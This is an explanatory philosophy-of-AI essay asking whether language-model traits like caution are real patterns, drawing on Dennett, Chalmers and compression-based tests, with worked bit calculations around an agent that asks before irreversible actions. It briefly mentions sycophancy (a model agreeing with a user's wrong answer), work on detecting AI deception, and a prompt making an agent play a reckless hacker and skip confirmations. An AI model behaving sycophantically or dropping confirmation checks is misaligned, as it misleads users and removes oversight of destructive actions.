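# Language Model Traits as Real Patterns Without a Dedicated Internal Realizer

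## What it means to say that a language model has a trait

People who build, test and use language models often describe them in words made for people, such as "cautious" or "sycophantic" (telling users what they want to hear). These words name traits, which are lasting tendencies to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would make such a description true. On one view, which draws on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a trait is real if attributing it to a model gives a compact description of the model's behavior and predicts it, even if no single part of the network produces that behavior. Realists about traits hold that a trait is real only if some internal state corresponds to it and causes the behavior.

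### The model, the act and the trait

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Its computations depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of text. The text the model receives is called the prompt, and it often begins with instructions that the user never sees, from the company running the service. While processing a prompt, the model computes temporary numbers called activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on a smaller set of chosen examples or with rewards for preferred answers.

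The user interacts with a persona, the character that the model presents in a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) point out in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that developers typically specify a persona in ordinary language at the start of the prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), and that a fine-tuned model may also have a default character. A prompt can easily replace this default, and Shanahan (2025) describes current dialogue agents as able to adopt an endless variety of personas if suitably prompted.

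The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. That belief is dispositional, and its counterpart in a neural network would lie in the weights. A judgment someone is making right now is occurrent, and its counterpart would lie in the activations. Traits are dispositional, so if a model has a trait, it has it even when it isn't running.

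Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write replies, manages a company's files and databases. It copies and renames files and restarts databases without comment, but it asks the person in charge to confirm before it deletes a customer table, pays an invoice or emails four thousand people. A single request is poor evidence of a lasting trait, since the agent may just have found a file name ambiguous. But if it asks week after week before deletions, payments and mass emails, and rarely before actions it could easily undo, then the description "cautious about irreversible actions" begins to be useful for predicting what it will do.

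Suppose further that the company's engineers look inside the network and find no component that produces the caution, and nothing they could remove to stop the asking without changing anything else. Is the caution real, or is it only a convenient way of talking about many separate events?

### Three stances

Dennett approaches such questions by first distinguishing three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do.

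From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do by applying the laws of nature to its actual state. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* remarks that this would be a prodigious task for a computer running a chess program, although possible in principle. The design stance leaves out most of the physics and relies on what the thing is for. Anyone who recognizes a clockwork clock can predict that it will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes without knowing anything about its springs. If the clock is broken, the prediction fails and one has to examine the springs. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs. A player facing a chess computer does this without thinking. The player assumes that the machine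 "wants" to win and "sees" that its queen is under attack, and so expects that it will probably move the queen.

Predicting behavior from beliefs and desires can take far less work than predicting it from physical details. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can easily predict that he will duck by supposing that he sees the brick and would rather not be hit. Dennett (1991) observes in *Real Patterns* that reaching the same prediction by following photons to his eye and neurotransmitters along his nerves is intractable and always will be. However, the intentional stance gives less precise predictions. Dennett estimates that even in chess it can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves.

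Someone watching the agent could in principle take any of the three stances. From the physical stance, they would have to follow the electrical state of the chips, which no human could do in practice. From the design stance, an engineer who knows that the prompt requires confirmation before deletions might predict the question from that. From the intentional stance, an observer predicts the question by supposing that the agent believes the table has no backup and wants to avoid a loss the user would regret. Much of the appeal of the intentional stance is that it extends to cases for which nobody wrote a rule, such as letting the company's web domain lapse, though its predictions can also most easily go wrong in those cases.

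Inferring beliefs from behavior is also harder with a language model than with a dog. An observer can be fairly sure what drives a dog (food, safety, rivals, mates) and can use this to infer what it believes from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behavior. An agent that asks before deleting data might want to protect the data, or it might equally want approval. The same paper notes that a purely conversational model has no clear line between acting and talking, which makes it hard to tell which of two contradictory assertions it believes. An agent is easier to judge in this respect because its actions can be checked against what it says. If it writes that it is always careful, anyone can check the logs to see whether it ran the delete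 command without asking.

### Beliefs and centers of gravity

Even if the intentional stance predicts a system well, it still seems fair to ask whether the system has beliefs or merely behaves as if it did. Dennett thinks this choice leaves something out, and he explains what by comparing beliefs to centers of gravity.

A center of gravity is a mathematical point with no color or weight of its own. It need not lie in any part of the object, and a ring's center of gravity is in the hole. Taking an object apart would not reveal its center of gravity, but naval architects still have to account for it because a ship can capsize if its center of gravity is too high.

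Dennett reports that critics attacked his comparison of beliefs to centers of gravity from opposite directions. The philosopher Peter Smith took centers of gravity to be useful simplifications that are strictly false, and objected that Dennett wants more than that for beliefs, since he holds that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern. Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, considered centers of gravity real because the sum of all the gravitational pulls on a body acts through its center of gravity. Dennett replies by asking which abstract objects are useful, rather than whether abstract objects exist in general. He defines "Dennett's lost sock center" as the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as any center of gravity, but it has no use. Dennett thinks centers of gravity deserve to count as real because they help to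 represent real forces clearly.

Trait words can also be useful or useless for prediction. An agent's tendency to use the word "table" in replies to people called Karl could be defined exactly, but it would almost certainly be as useless as the lost sock center. The claim is that caution, like the ring's center of gravity, summarizes something about the whole system that matters for prediction, and that it would be a mistake to look for a part of the system that is caution.

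Dennett calls his position mild realism. In *Real Patterns* he makes the test more exact. Roughly, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a complete listing of the data. He contrasts his view with that of Jerry Fodor, who wanted the pattern to appear as structures in the brain as well. Dennett says he aims only to show that mild realism about psychological states is quite possibly right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler things.

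The ring's center of gravity shows that something can be legitimate without being a part of anything, but it doesn't show that the agent's caution is legitimate in the same way. Physics has a formula for calculating a body's center of gravity from its distribution of mass, whereas nobody has a formula for calculating a network's degree of caution from its weights. The case for the agent's caution therefore has to rest on evidence about the agent.

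### From beliefs to traits

Dennett wrote mainly about beliefs and desires, and some things change when his view moves to traits.

A belief has a content, such as *that the table has no backup*, and we can use it to predict what an agent will do only if we also know what the agent wants. "Cautious" has no such content, and to call an agent cautious is to predict that it will ask in most situations of a certain kind, whatever it believes about a particular table. An exception is therefore weaker evidence against a trait than against a belief. An agent that fails to ask before one deletion in fifty can still be cautious.

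A trait such as caution must also persist from one message to the next, whereas a model can properly drop its belief that data will be lost as soon as a message mentions a backup.

Dennett's intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but many traits are departures from rationality. For example, a sycophantic model agrees with a user's wrong answer, while an observer who assumed only that the model was rational and wanted to help would predict a correction. The observer could predict the agreement by adding a desire to please, but would have to infer that desire from the record of the model's behavior, not from general principles about what an agent ought to want. In practice, trait claims depend on the behavioral record far more than Dennett's favorite examples do.

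Traits are in one respect an easier case than beliefs, because hardly anybody thinks a trait must be a separate thing in the head. A hot-tempered man is simply one who flares up at small provocations and cools down slowly. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that having any attitude, including a belief, is likewise primarily a matter of having a profile of dispositions, one that matches closely enough what ordinary people regard as characteristic of that attitude. He opposes this to theories that require a particular stored content or some other deep structure. His account is controversial for belief but sounds close to common sense for hot temper, so someone who rejects Dennett's view of belief could accept a similar view of a trait such as caution.

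### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

Dennett's position is a form of interpretivism, the view that a system has a mental state or trait if its behavior is well predicted by interpreting it as having one. Chalmers places Dennett, after W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, in a line of broadly behaviorist programs that have gradually fallen out of favor. Interpretivism is now a minority view, and philosophers have mostly moved to theories that also take internal facts into account.

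In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems people converse with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behavior, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivists define belief in the same way, but Chalmers uses the definition to introduce a new term and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. He calls this view quasi-interpretivism.

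Two people who disagree about machine minds can then agree that the agent quasi-believes the table has no backup, and predict what it will do. Chalmers concedes that the notion applies easily, even to simple systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him granting that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, can be interpreted as believing that the apartment has a certain shape and as desiring to cover it.

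The idea also applies to traits. An agent is quasi-cautious if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a cautious agent. But the prefix matters less here. If a trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, then an agent with the tendency has the trait, and "quasi" mainly avoids implying that the agent worries about consequences as a careful person would.

Congdon objects that these states are too unstable to deserve the name. He writes that a model's quasi-beliefs invert as soon as it is told to play a villain. If one prompt can do that, the observer is describing a prediction tied to its context, and psychological vocabulary is of little use. This is a practical worry for the running example, because a line in the prompt telling the agent to play a reckless hacker might well stop it from asking questions.

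Chalmers anticipates the objection that models' behavior is too unstable to interpret. He replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and that a model can have many quasi-beliefs while lacking them in the areas where its behavior is erratic. Whether models are consistent enough is then an empirical question, and there is now some evidence on it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly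 capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

That is good evidence against one form of the objection, which says that a model's answers merely follow the wording of each question. It doesn't address the villain case, because Smolin and Wilder varied what they asked for but didn't tell the models to take on a different character between questions.

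A better answer to the villain example is to specify what has the trait. Keeling and Street argue that mental states belong to the character that emerges in a conversation, and that it is a mistake to look for them inside the model. They argue only that this account is plausible, but even someone who doesn't accept all of it can agree that a villain's opinions are not evidence about the assistant's. On this reading, the agent's caution is a trait of the model in its usual persona, under a certain kind of prompt. Congdon's observation then limits the claim, quite severely if the prompts that remove the caution turn out to be common.

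### Realizers and changed conditions

Even on Dennett's view, something produces the agent's questions. The realizer of a trait is whatever in or around the system produces the behavior the trait describes. For the agent, the realizer might be a sentence in the prompt that requires confirmation, together with the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

A dedicated realizer of a trait is a single identifiable internal state or component whose function is to produce that trait. For example, Chalmers allows that a thermostat has a goal of sorts, such as keeping a room at 70 degrees. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the dial setting is the dedicated realizer of that goal, and turning the dial changes the goal without changing the rest of the device.

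Many things we accept as real have a realizer but no dedicated one. Keeling and Street mention the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. A glider is a small shape of five "on" cells that travels diagonally across the grid. The cells themselves stay in place, and different cells realize the glider as it travels.

It can be hard to tell which kind one is looking at. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay, borrows Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which is real enough to shop with although it runs on many machines. No single machine is the cart, but a programmer would expect to find a record in the software whose whole purpose is to list the cart's contents, and at that level the cart does have a dedicated realizer. The engineers who found no part for caution in the agent may also have been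 looking at the wrong level.

How much this matters depends on the conditions in which the agent will be used. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone observed a behavior and those in which they predict it. Suppose the company observed its agent only during office hours, when someone was there to answer its questions, and now wants to run it overnight, when nobody will be. The record of daytime questions is still accurate, but whether it predicts what the agent will do at night depends on what produced those questions. An agent that asked because its prompt told it to ask the person on duty may behave quite differently when nobody is on duty.

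## How to test whether a trait description compresses behavior

To apply Dennett's test of a shorter description to the agent, we need a record of what the agent did and a way to write that record with and without the claim that the agent is cautious. We measure the length of each version in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Dennett explains the test with pictures made of dots, for which the arithmetic is easy to check.

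### Bar codes with noise

Dennett prints six small pictures, which he calls frames and labels A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which gives five black squares with white gaps between them. He calls this pattern "bar code". The program also added noise, in different amounts, by changing some dots at random.

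Suppose someone wants to send one of the frames to a friend. The sender can list the dots in order ("black, white, white"), which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map, and it works for any frame, including one without a pattern. For frame D, the sender can write something shorter, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ...". Bar code is a real pattern in frame D because this description is shorter than the bit map, and Dennett adds that the pattern would be real even if nobody could come up with the shorter description. He builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a verbatim copy will preserve it.

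How much the sender saves depends on the noise. *Emergence* (Bedau and Humphreys, 2008) reprints Dennett's paper with noise ratios of 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 percent for frames A to F. These ratios agree with Dennett's text, where he gives 25 percent for A and C, describes D as almost perfect, and says nobody could see that F is anything but noise.

The remark about F also settles what "50 percent noise" means. If the program had replaced half the dots with random ones, about half of the replacements would have been right by luck, and the squares would still show. So the ratio has to be the chance that a dot flips to the wrong color. If each dot flips independently with probability p, the best possible code needs on average H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot to record the exceptions. For 900 dots this gives:

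| Frame | Chance that a dot flips | Bits to list the exceptions | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

These figures don't include the bits needed to state the bar-code rule itself. In frame E, the rule must take fewer than 77 bits for the message to be shorter than the bit map, and in frame F any rule makes it longer.

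The table's figures also assume an efficient code for the exceptions. Dennett's example lists exceptions by number, and it takes about 9.8 bits to pick one dot out of 900. The nine or so exceptions in frame D therefore take about 88 bits, well under the 900 bits of the bit map. The 225 or so exceptions in frame A take about 2,200 bits, more than twice the bit map, so a tester who used this code would wrongly conclude that frame A has no pattern. A code that records the gaps between exceptions comes close to the figure in the table.

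A fair test has to count what the receiver must already know as part of a description's length. Dennett discusses the example of sending only the letter "F" in a footnote. The receiver has to know already what F looks like, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names up to 900 bits long. Similarly, the word "cautious" has only eight letters, but nobody can reconstruct the agent's behavior from it without knowing which actions it covers.

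Dennett also points out that frame B would look random to us if someone rewrote its 900 bits in hexadecimal notation, which packs four bits into each character. The pattern would still be there. An agent's log, with its thousands of lines of commands and file paths, is more like the hexadecimal version than the picture. A tester who looks through it and finds no useful description has only weak evidence that none exists.

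### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett uses the Game of Life to show how much larger the savings can be. In this grid a cell with exactly two "on" neighbors stays as it is, a cell with three turns on, and every other cell turns off. In principle, one can build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, out of gliders and similar shapes. Dennett quotes William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing version would take about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimeter wide, the screen would be three kilometers across.

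Dennett then supposes that the machine is playing chess against itself. Someone who didn't know this would learn almost nothing from looking at the dots, but someone who guessed it could read off the position on the board, work out white's best move, and translate that move back into the stream of gliders that should appear next. Dennett compares doing this in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, and calls the difference "stupendous". Listing one generation takes ten trillion bits, whereas a chess position fits into a few hundred bits and the choice among thirty or so legal moves takes about five.

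The chess description gets some predictions wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. The rule of the grid is always right and very short, but it is useless to a human observer because applying it requires the state of every cell and an enormous number of steps. A shorter description can therefore be harder to use, and much of the force of Dennett's example comes from how easy the chess description is to use.

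Comparing a trait description such as "cautious" with a list of all the activations in the agent's network is too weak a test. Almost any description that predicts the agent's behavior better than chance will pass, including ones that have nothing to do with caution. To learn whether "cautious" in particular is worth saying, we have to compare it with other short descriptions of the same behavior.

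### The two-part formula

Information theorists call the length of the shortest program that outputs a string its Kolmogorov complexity. It makes Dennett's idea exact, but no general method can compute it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, proposes using total description length instead, which people can calculate or approximate once they have settled on a class of descriptions and a code:

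total length = L(description) + L(data given description)

Under the minimum description length principle, the best candidate pattern is the one that needs the fewest total bits. The total includes the bits needed to state the pattern and the bits needed to recover the exact data from it, which mostly list exceptions.

Gładziejewski illustrates this with the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. A model that repeats "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state (ignoring the instruction to repeat) and gets 10 digits wrong. At one bit per error, the total is 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying the whole string takes 16. By this principle, the second model is the best of the three, though it is neither the simplest nor the most accurate.

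But the example leaves out a better model. The string is exactly "01101110" written twice, and describing it that way takes 8 bits and makes no errors. The example still illustrates the formula, but the same kind of omission can happen when testing traits. The method ranks only the descriptions somebody has proposed, so the winner may be worse than one nobody has thought of.

### A thousand episodes

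Suppose the company logs 1,000 episodes in which someone requests an action and the agent either asks for confirmation or doesn't. The agent asks in 475 of the 500 episodes where the action is irreversible (95 percent) and in 75 of the 500 where it is easy to undo (15 percent). How many bits does it take to tell a receiver who has the requests, but not the agent's responses, in which episodes the agent asked for confirmation?

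Sending a "yes" or "no" for each of the 1,000 episodes takes 1,000 bits. The sender could instead start by stating that the agent asks 55 percent of the time overall. Since H(0.55) is about 0.993, the responses then take 993 bits. Stating the rate also takes some bits. A rate estimated from n episodes is only accurate to within about 1/√n, so there is no point in stating it more precisely, and the usual allowance is half of log₂ n, which is 5 bits here. The total is about 998 bits, so the base rate on its own saves only about 2 bits.

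The trait description uses two rates:

- The 500 irreversible cases cost 500 × H(0.95), or 143 bits.
- The 500 reversible cases cost 500 × H(0.15), or 305 bits.
- Stating the two rates costs about 4.5 bits each, or 9 bits.

The total is about 457 bits, which is 541 fewer than the base rate needs. (Two thirds of what remains comes from the reversible cases. The agent is quite predictable before deletions and much less so before renaming files.)

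However, the receiver can use the two rates only by knowing which actions are irreversible, so the sender has to transmit that too. Marking the 500 irreversible episodes one by one would take about 995 bits, more than the trait description saves, so the sender needs a general rule. Suppose the agent has forty tools (copy, rename, delete, pay and so on) and whether an action is irreversible depends only on the tool. Then the rule takes one bit per tool, or 40 bits, and the trait description still saves 501 bits.

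In practice the rule will be messier, because deleting a table is reversible if there is a backup. Good compression stores English text at roughly two bits per character, so 541 bits can hold about 270 characters of explanation. That is enough for a sentence or two about backups, payments and outgoing mail, but not for a page of special cases.

The rule also has to be accurate. If it misclassifies one in ten episodes of each kind, the agent asks in 87 percent of the cases labeled irreversible and 23 percent of those labeled reversible. The saving then drops from 541 bits to 321, before subtracting the bits needed to state the rule.

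### Choices to make before counting

The numbers depend on what counts as one episode. An agent deleting three hundred old tables may ask once and then delete them all. That could count as one confirmed action or as one confirmed action followed by 299 unconfirmed ones, so the confirmation rate could be 100% or less than 1%. Counting each decision that the user could have answered separately seems most sensible, but the tester should settle this before looking at the results.

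Repetition causes a related problem because the calculation treats episodes as independent. If the log contains only a hundred different requests, each repeated ten times, it has far less information than a thousand independent episodes would. With a hundred episodes, the trait saves about 52 bits, and marking forty tools would use up most of that.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. A stronger baseline than the overall base rate is a table that gives a separate rate for each of the forty tools and never mentions reversibility. With 25 episodes per tool, the table's rates take about 93 bits to encode, compared with 49 for the trait's two rates and forty marks. The table fits the record at least as well as the trait does, so the trait saves at most 44 bits. This is much less impressive than 541 bits, but arguably a fairer comparison. The total also leaves out the trait's ability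 to predict behavior with a forty-first tool, which the table can't do, once someone decides whether the tool's effects can be undone.

How much noise to accept depends on what the description is for. Dennett distinguishes three attitudes: we may want every exception, want to know only that the pattern holds with 25 percent noise, or ignore the noise altogether. An engineer investigating a lost table needs the exceptions, while a manager deciding how many people should answer the agent's questions can work with the rates.

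People who tolerate different amounts of error may settle on different patterns. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

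The same could happen with the agent. Suppose that 70 of its 75 needless questions concern the live customer database, which accounts for only 100 of the reversible episodes. Adding "and before touching live customer data" to the description reduces the total from 457 bits to about 282. The longer description is better by this measure, but many people will keep saying "cautious about irreversible actions" because it is easier to remember and nearly as useful.

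Bits measure how surprising an error is, not how much damage it does. Under the trait description, an irreversible action taken without asking takes 4.3 bits to encode, and a needless question takes 2.7. But the action may destroy a customer table, while the question takes ten seconds of somebody's time. A company could reasonably accept that the agent is cautious and still refuse to give it access to the database, because five unconfirmed actions in a hundred are too many.

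Finally, the tester needs held-out data, meaning episodes not used to write the description. Anyone who reads the 25 irreversible cases in which the agent failed to ask can find reasons to reclassify them ("that table was only a draft") until the trait fits perfectly. The formula would penalize these extra clauses if the tester counted them all, but people are bad at counting the clauses they add afterward. It is safer to write the rule and fit the rates on 800 episodes, then measure how many bits it takes to encode the remaining 200. If the agent keeps behaving the same way, this should take about 90 bits with the trait description and about 199 with the base rate. This guards against tailoring the description to the log, but it can't distinguish between descriptions that disagree only about kinds of cases the log doesn't contain.

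### McAllister: every pattern has an equal claim

The procedure assumes that compression separates patterns that deserve to count as real from patterns that don't. McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that nothing separates them. He treats a pattern as one component of a dataset and whatever remains after subtracting it as noise. Any series of numbers the same length as the data can be subtracted in this way, so every dataset contains every pattern at some level of noise.

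Scientists often find several patterns in one dataset. McAllister's example is the height of the sea. The surface is about twenty kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the earth's mass is uneven. It is also about 0.2 meters higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, which oceanographers attribute to local causes such as currents and wind. Someone studying the earth's rotation would treat everything except the twenty-kilometer difference as noise.

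McAllister sets two conditions for any criterion for separating real patterns from bogus ones. It must not presuppose which structures the world contains, and it must not depend on our interests or conventions. A rule that counts only patterns with less than 10 percent noise as real would break the second condition.

He then argues that compression is not a reliable criterion because it depends on what else is in the data. Suppose one pattern in a dataset has a real cause and a second has none. Changing the other influences on the data could produce a new dataset that the second pattern compresses better, even though the real cause operates exactly as before.

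Suppose the agent keeps its rates of 95 and 15 percent but moves to a department where only 20 requests in 1,000 are irreversible. The trait description now saves about 43 bits over the base rate instead of 541, and subtracting the bits needed for the forty marks leaves about 3. The saving has shrunk even though the agent has not changed, so McAllister is right that its size is not a property of the agent alone, and it should not be treated as a measure of how cautious the agent is. A tester can therefore report the two rates along with the saving and state which mix of requests the saving refers to.

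McAllister's argument about prediction is less convincing. Dennett also expects a real pattern to support better-than-chance predictions. McAllister replies that a pattern which fails on new data is still present there, only with more noise, and that calling it unreal for that reason means picking an arbitrary noise level. But 50 percent noise is not an arbitrary level for black and white dots, because a random series of dots will match about half of any frame, and listing the exceptions then takes as many bits as the bit map. For a record in which one answer is more common than the other, the corresponding point is where a description does no better than the base rate.

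McAllister could answer that beating the base rate matters to us but has no bearing on what exists. He may be right if the question is his own, whether a pattern in the data is evidence of some structure in the world. He thinks every pattern is such evidence, because something must have caused each component of the data. He mentions astrophysicists who discarded the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their measurements of starlight. In 2005 the astronomer R. Elizabeth Griffin used those marks to study how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century.

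A trait tester asks a narrower question, whether describing the agent as cautious helps to predict its behavior, and McAllister agrees that investigators may choose patterns to suit their purposes. But if McAllister is right, the tester can't infer one particular cause inside the agent from good compression. Dennett never answered McAllister's chapter. He had planned to write a short response to every contribution to the book but died unexpectedly, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview with one of the book's editors.

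### Millhouse: how much interpretation does the pattern need?

That editor, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, thinks compression is not enough for a different reason. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), he argues that how data scientists actually work undermines Dennett's reading of high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine-grained behavior. Two quite different algorithms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and a compressed record of these fits both algorithms equally well, which is one difficulty for any such reading.

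Millhouse instead considers how much work it takes to find the pattern in the system. The more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute, where he developed the idea, illustrates it with an experiment meant to warn scientists against reading too much into their data. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. The pattern came from the many processing steps between the scan and the claim about perspective-taking.

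Testing a trait description also involves interpreting the data. The tester has to decide whether "I'll delete the table now unless you object" counts as asking for confirmation, and whether a comment in a log file that no user will open does. A tester who counts both, and excuses the remaining failures because the agent "must have assumed" permission, can make almost any agent look cautious. The tester can guard against this using behavioral evidence alone, by writing down the rules for classifying episodes, counting their length as part of the description, and giving them to two people who don't know what result the tester wants. If the rules are short and the two people's classifications agree, the tester has probably not read the pattern into the log.

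We can also apply Millhouse's criterion to the network's internal states. We would then need a short program that takes those states and identifies which of them amount to regarding an action as irreversible. This test is much more demanding, and no log of questions and answers can satisfy it. It comes close to the realist demand for an internal cause, although the relevant states could be scattered across the network as long as the program that finds them is short.

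### Ladyman and Ross: patterns we could do without

James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general theory of what exists, adding a condition to avoid the many overlapping patterns that Dennett tolerates. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, state this condition as a non-redundancy principle: we should accept all and only the patterns that a complete reconstruction of the data requires.

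Ladyman and Ross require a real pattern to be projectible, which means roughly that we can use it to calculate cases nobody has observed yet. It must also carry information about some data more economically than the bit map does, and there must be no simpler real pattern that is enough to calculate the same data. They measure economy by logical depth, the number of steps it takes to produce a string from its shortest program. This measure is unusual, but it fits the chess player well, because the problem with the Game of Life's rule was the number of steps, not the rule's length.

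Suñé and Martínez show that the definition includes patterns it should exclude. They construct a dataset from three random strings of 200 megabytes each, written one after another and then repeated. The first string is a real pattern in this dataset because it occurs twice. The same string with 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise added to the end is obviously redundant, but it also passes the test, because it still carries information about the data and nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce the whole dataset. They propose instead that a pattern is dispensable if a simpler pattern provides all the information it does about the data.

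A trait description should include only the parts that improve prediction. "Cautious about irreversible actions and fond of semicolons" predicts the agent's questions exactly as well as the first half alone, so the tester should drop the second half. If someone proposes that the agent is also deferential, the tester can check how many bits "deferential" saves for a receiver who already has "cautious". If it saves none, the two words don't describe two traits, at least for this record.

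McAllister also objects to Ladyman and Ross. He argues that their condition allows at most one real pattern in any dataset, and that they give no reason to believe the world works that way. Someone testing a trait description need not take a side, because dropping a redundant word from a description of the agent is sensible whether or not redundancy has anything to do with existence.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman adds the condition that real things show up in more than one kind of data. Physicists accepted atoms once several unrelated methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Ladyman considers the Game of Life misleading in this respect because it offers only one kind of data, the states of the cells. The thousand episodes have the same weakness, since they record only whether the agent asked. If the agent also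 makes backups before deleting things, or tries a command on a copy first, that behavior would support the claim of caution in a way that another thousand questions would not.

Suñé and Martínez point out that any random string counts as a real pattern in a "dataset" created to contain it twice. They conclude that such definitions of a real pattern are interesting only for data that come from the world. Similarly, someone could make an agent look cautious by writing 500 test requests that are all slight variations on "delete the customer table". If the company has a log of real requests, it can easily avoid this problem by sampling from the log.

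### The choice of language

Every length in this section depends on the language used to write descriptions. In English, "irreversible" is one word, but an invented language could need a paragraph to express it and have a single word for an arbitrary category, such as actions that were requested on a Tuesday or involve a file whose name begins with Q. A tester might therefore seem able to make any trait real by choosing a suitable vocabulary.

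Suñé and Martínez point out that Kolmogorov complexity differs between general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, because a message in one language can begin with a translation program for the other, which the sender includes only once. With enough data, this constant becomes negligible. If the agent keeps the same rates over 100,000 episodes, the trait description saves about 54,000 bits compared with the base rate, more than any plausible definition of "irreversible" would add to the message.

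The choice of description language matters in small samples, because changing the language can easily alter a description's length by more than the trait saves. Over ten episodes, describing an agent as cautious would save about five bits, which is less than almost any definition of "cautious" would take. Over 1,000 episodes it would save about 500 bits, so the trait passes if its definition takes 100 bits and fails if it takes 600. The tester should therefore fix the language in advance and use it for every rival description. Ordinary English is a reasonable choice, since the people who will rely on the description already know it. If the trait description is only a few dozen bits shorter than its best rival, the tester should collect more episodes before calling the agent cautious.

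## How to check that a trait holds across ordinary situations

The thousand episodes in the company's log came from one agent doing one job. A trait should hold across a range of situations, so the next step is to check whether the agent's behavior with customer tables predicts its behavior with invoices, mailing lists and web domains. The tester changes only the situation, not the model. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how to test this in people, and their methods are more useful for language models than their questionnaires.

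### Low correlations in people

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and concluded that people's behavior in one situation poorly predicts their behavior in another. The correlations rarely rose much above 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. With correlations that low, a child who cheats on a test is only somewhat more likely than other children to lie about a broken window.

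*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) mentions experiments which suggest that people become more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they hear a lawnmower. Situationists used findings like these to argue that traits explain and predict very little. Critics either question such experiments or revise the idea of a trait to allow for the influence of situations.

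In 1979, Seymour Epstein answered Mischel by arguing that a single act, like a single exam question, depends too much on luck to reveal much about a person, so one should average over many. If behavior in one situation correlates at r with behavior in another, the average over k situations has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). This is the correlation we should expect between that average and an average over k other situations of the same sort. With r = 0.3 and ten situations, the reliability is 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81.

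| Situations averaged | Correlation with an equally long new average | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The values in the last column cannot exceed the square root of 0.3, about 0.55, no matter how many situations you average. A long record therefore predicts someone's overall behavior well, but predicts what they will do on a particular occasion only moderately well.

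The choice of what to average over also matters. Mischel and Philip Peake objected that averaging a student's punctuality over many days shows that the student is reliably punctual, which nobody had denied. It doesn't show that punctual students also take neat notes. Similarly, running the same deletion request through an agent a hundred times shows how reliably the agent handles that request, but not whether it shows the same trait in other situations.

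Mischel later developed a more constructive answer with Yuichi Shoda and other colleagues. They watched children at a summer camp and found that some became aggressive when an adult warned them and others when another child approached them, and that these differences tended to persist. They called such a pattern an if-then profile. Suppose one agent asks for confirmation before every deletion but no payment, and another before every payment but no deletion. If their irreversible actions are half deletions and half payments, both agents ask half the time, but anyone who knows their profiles can predict almost perfectly when each will ask.

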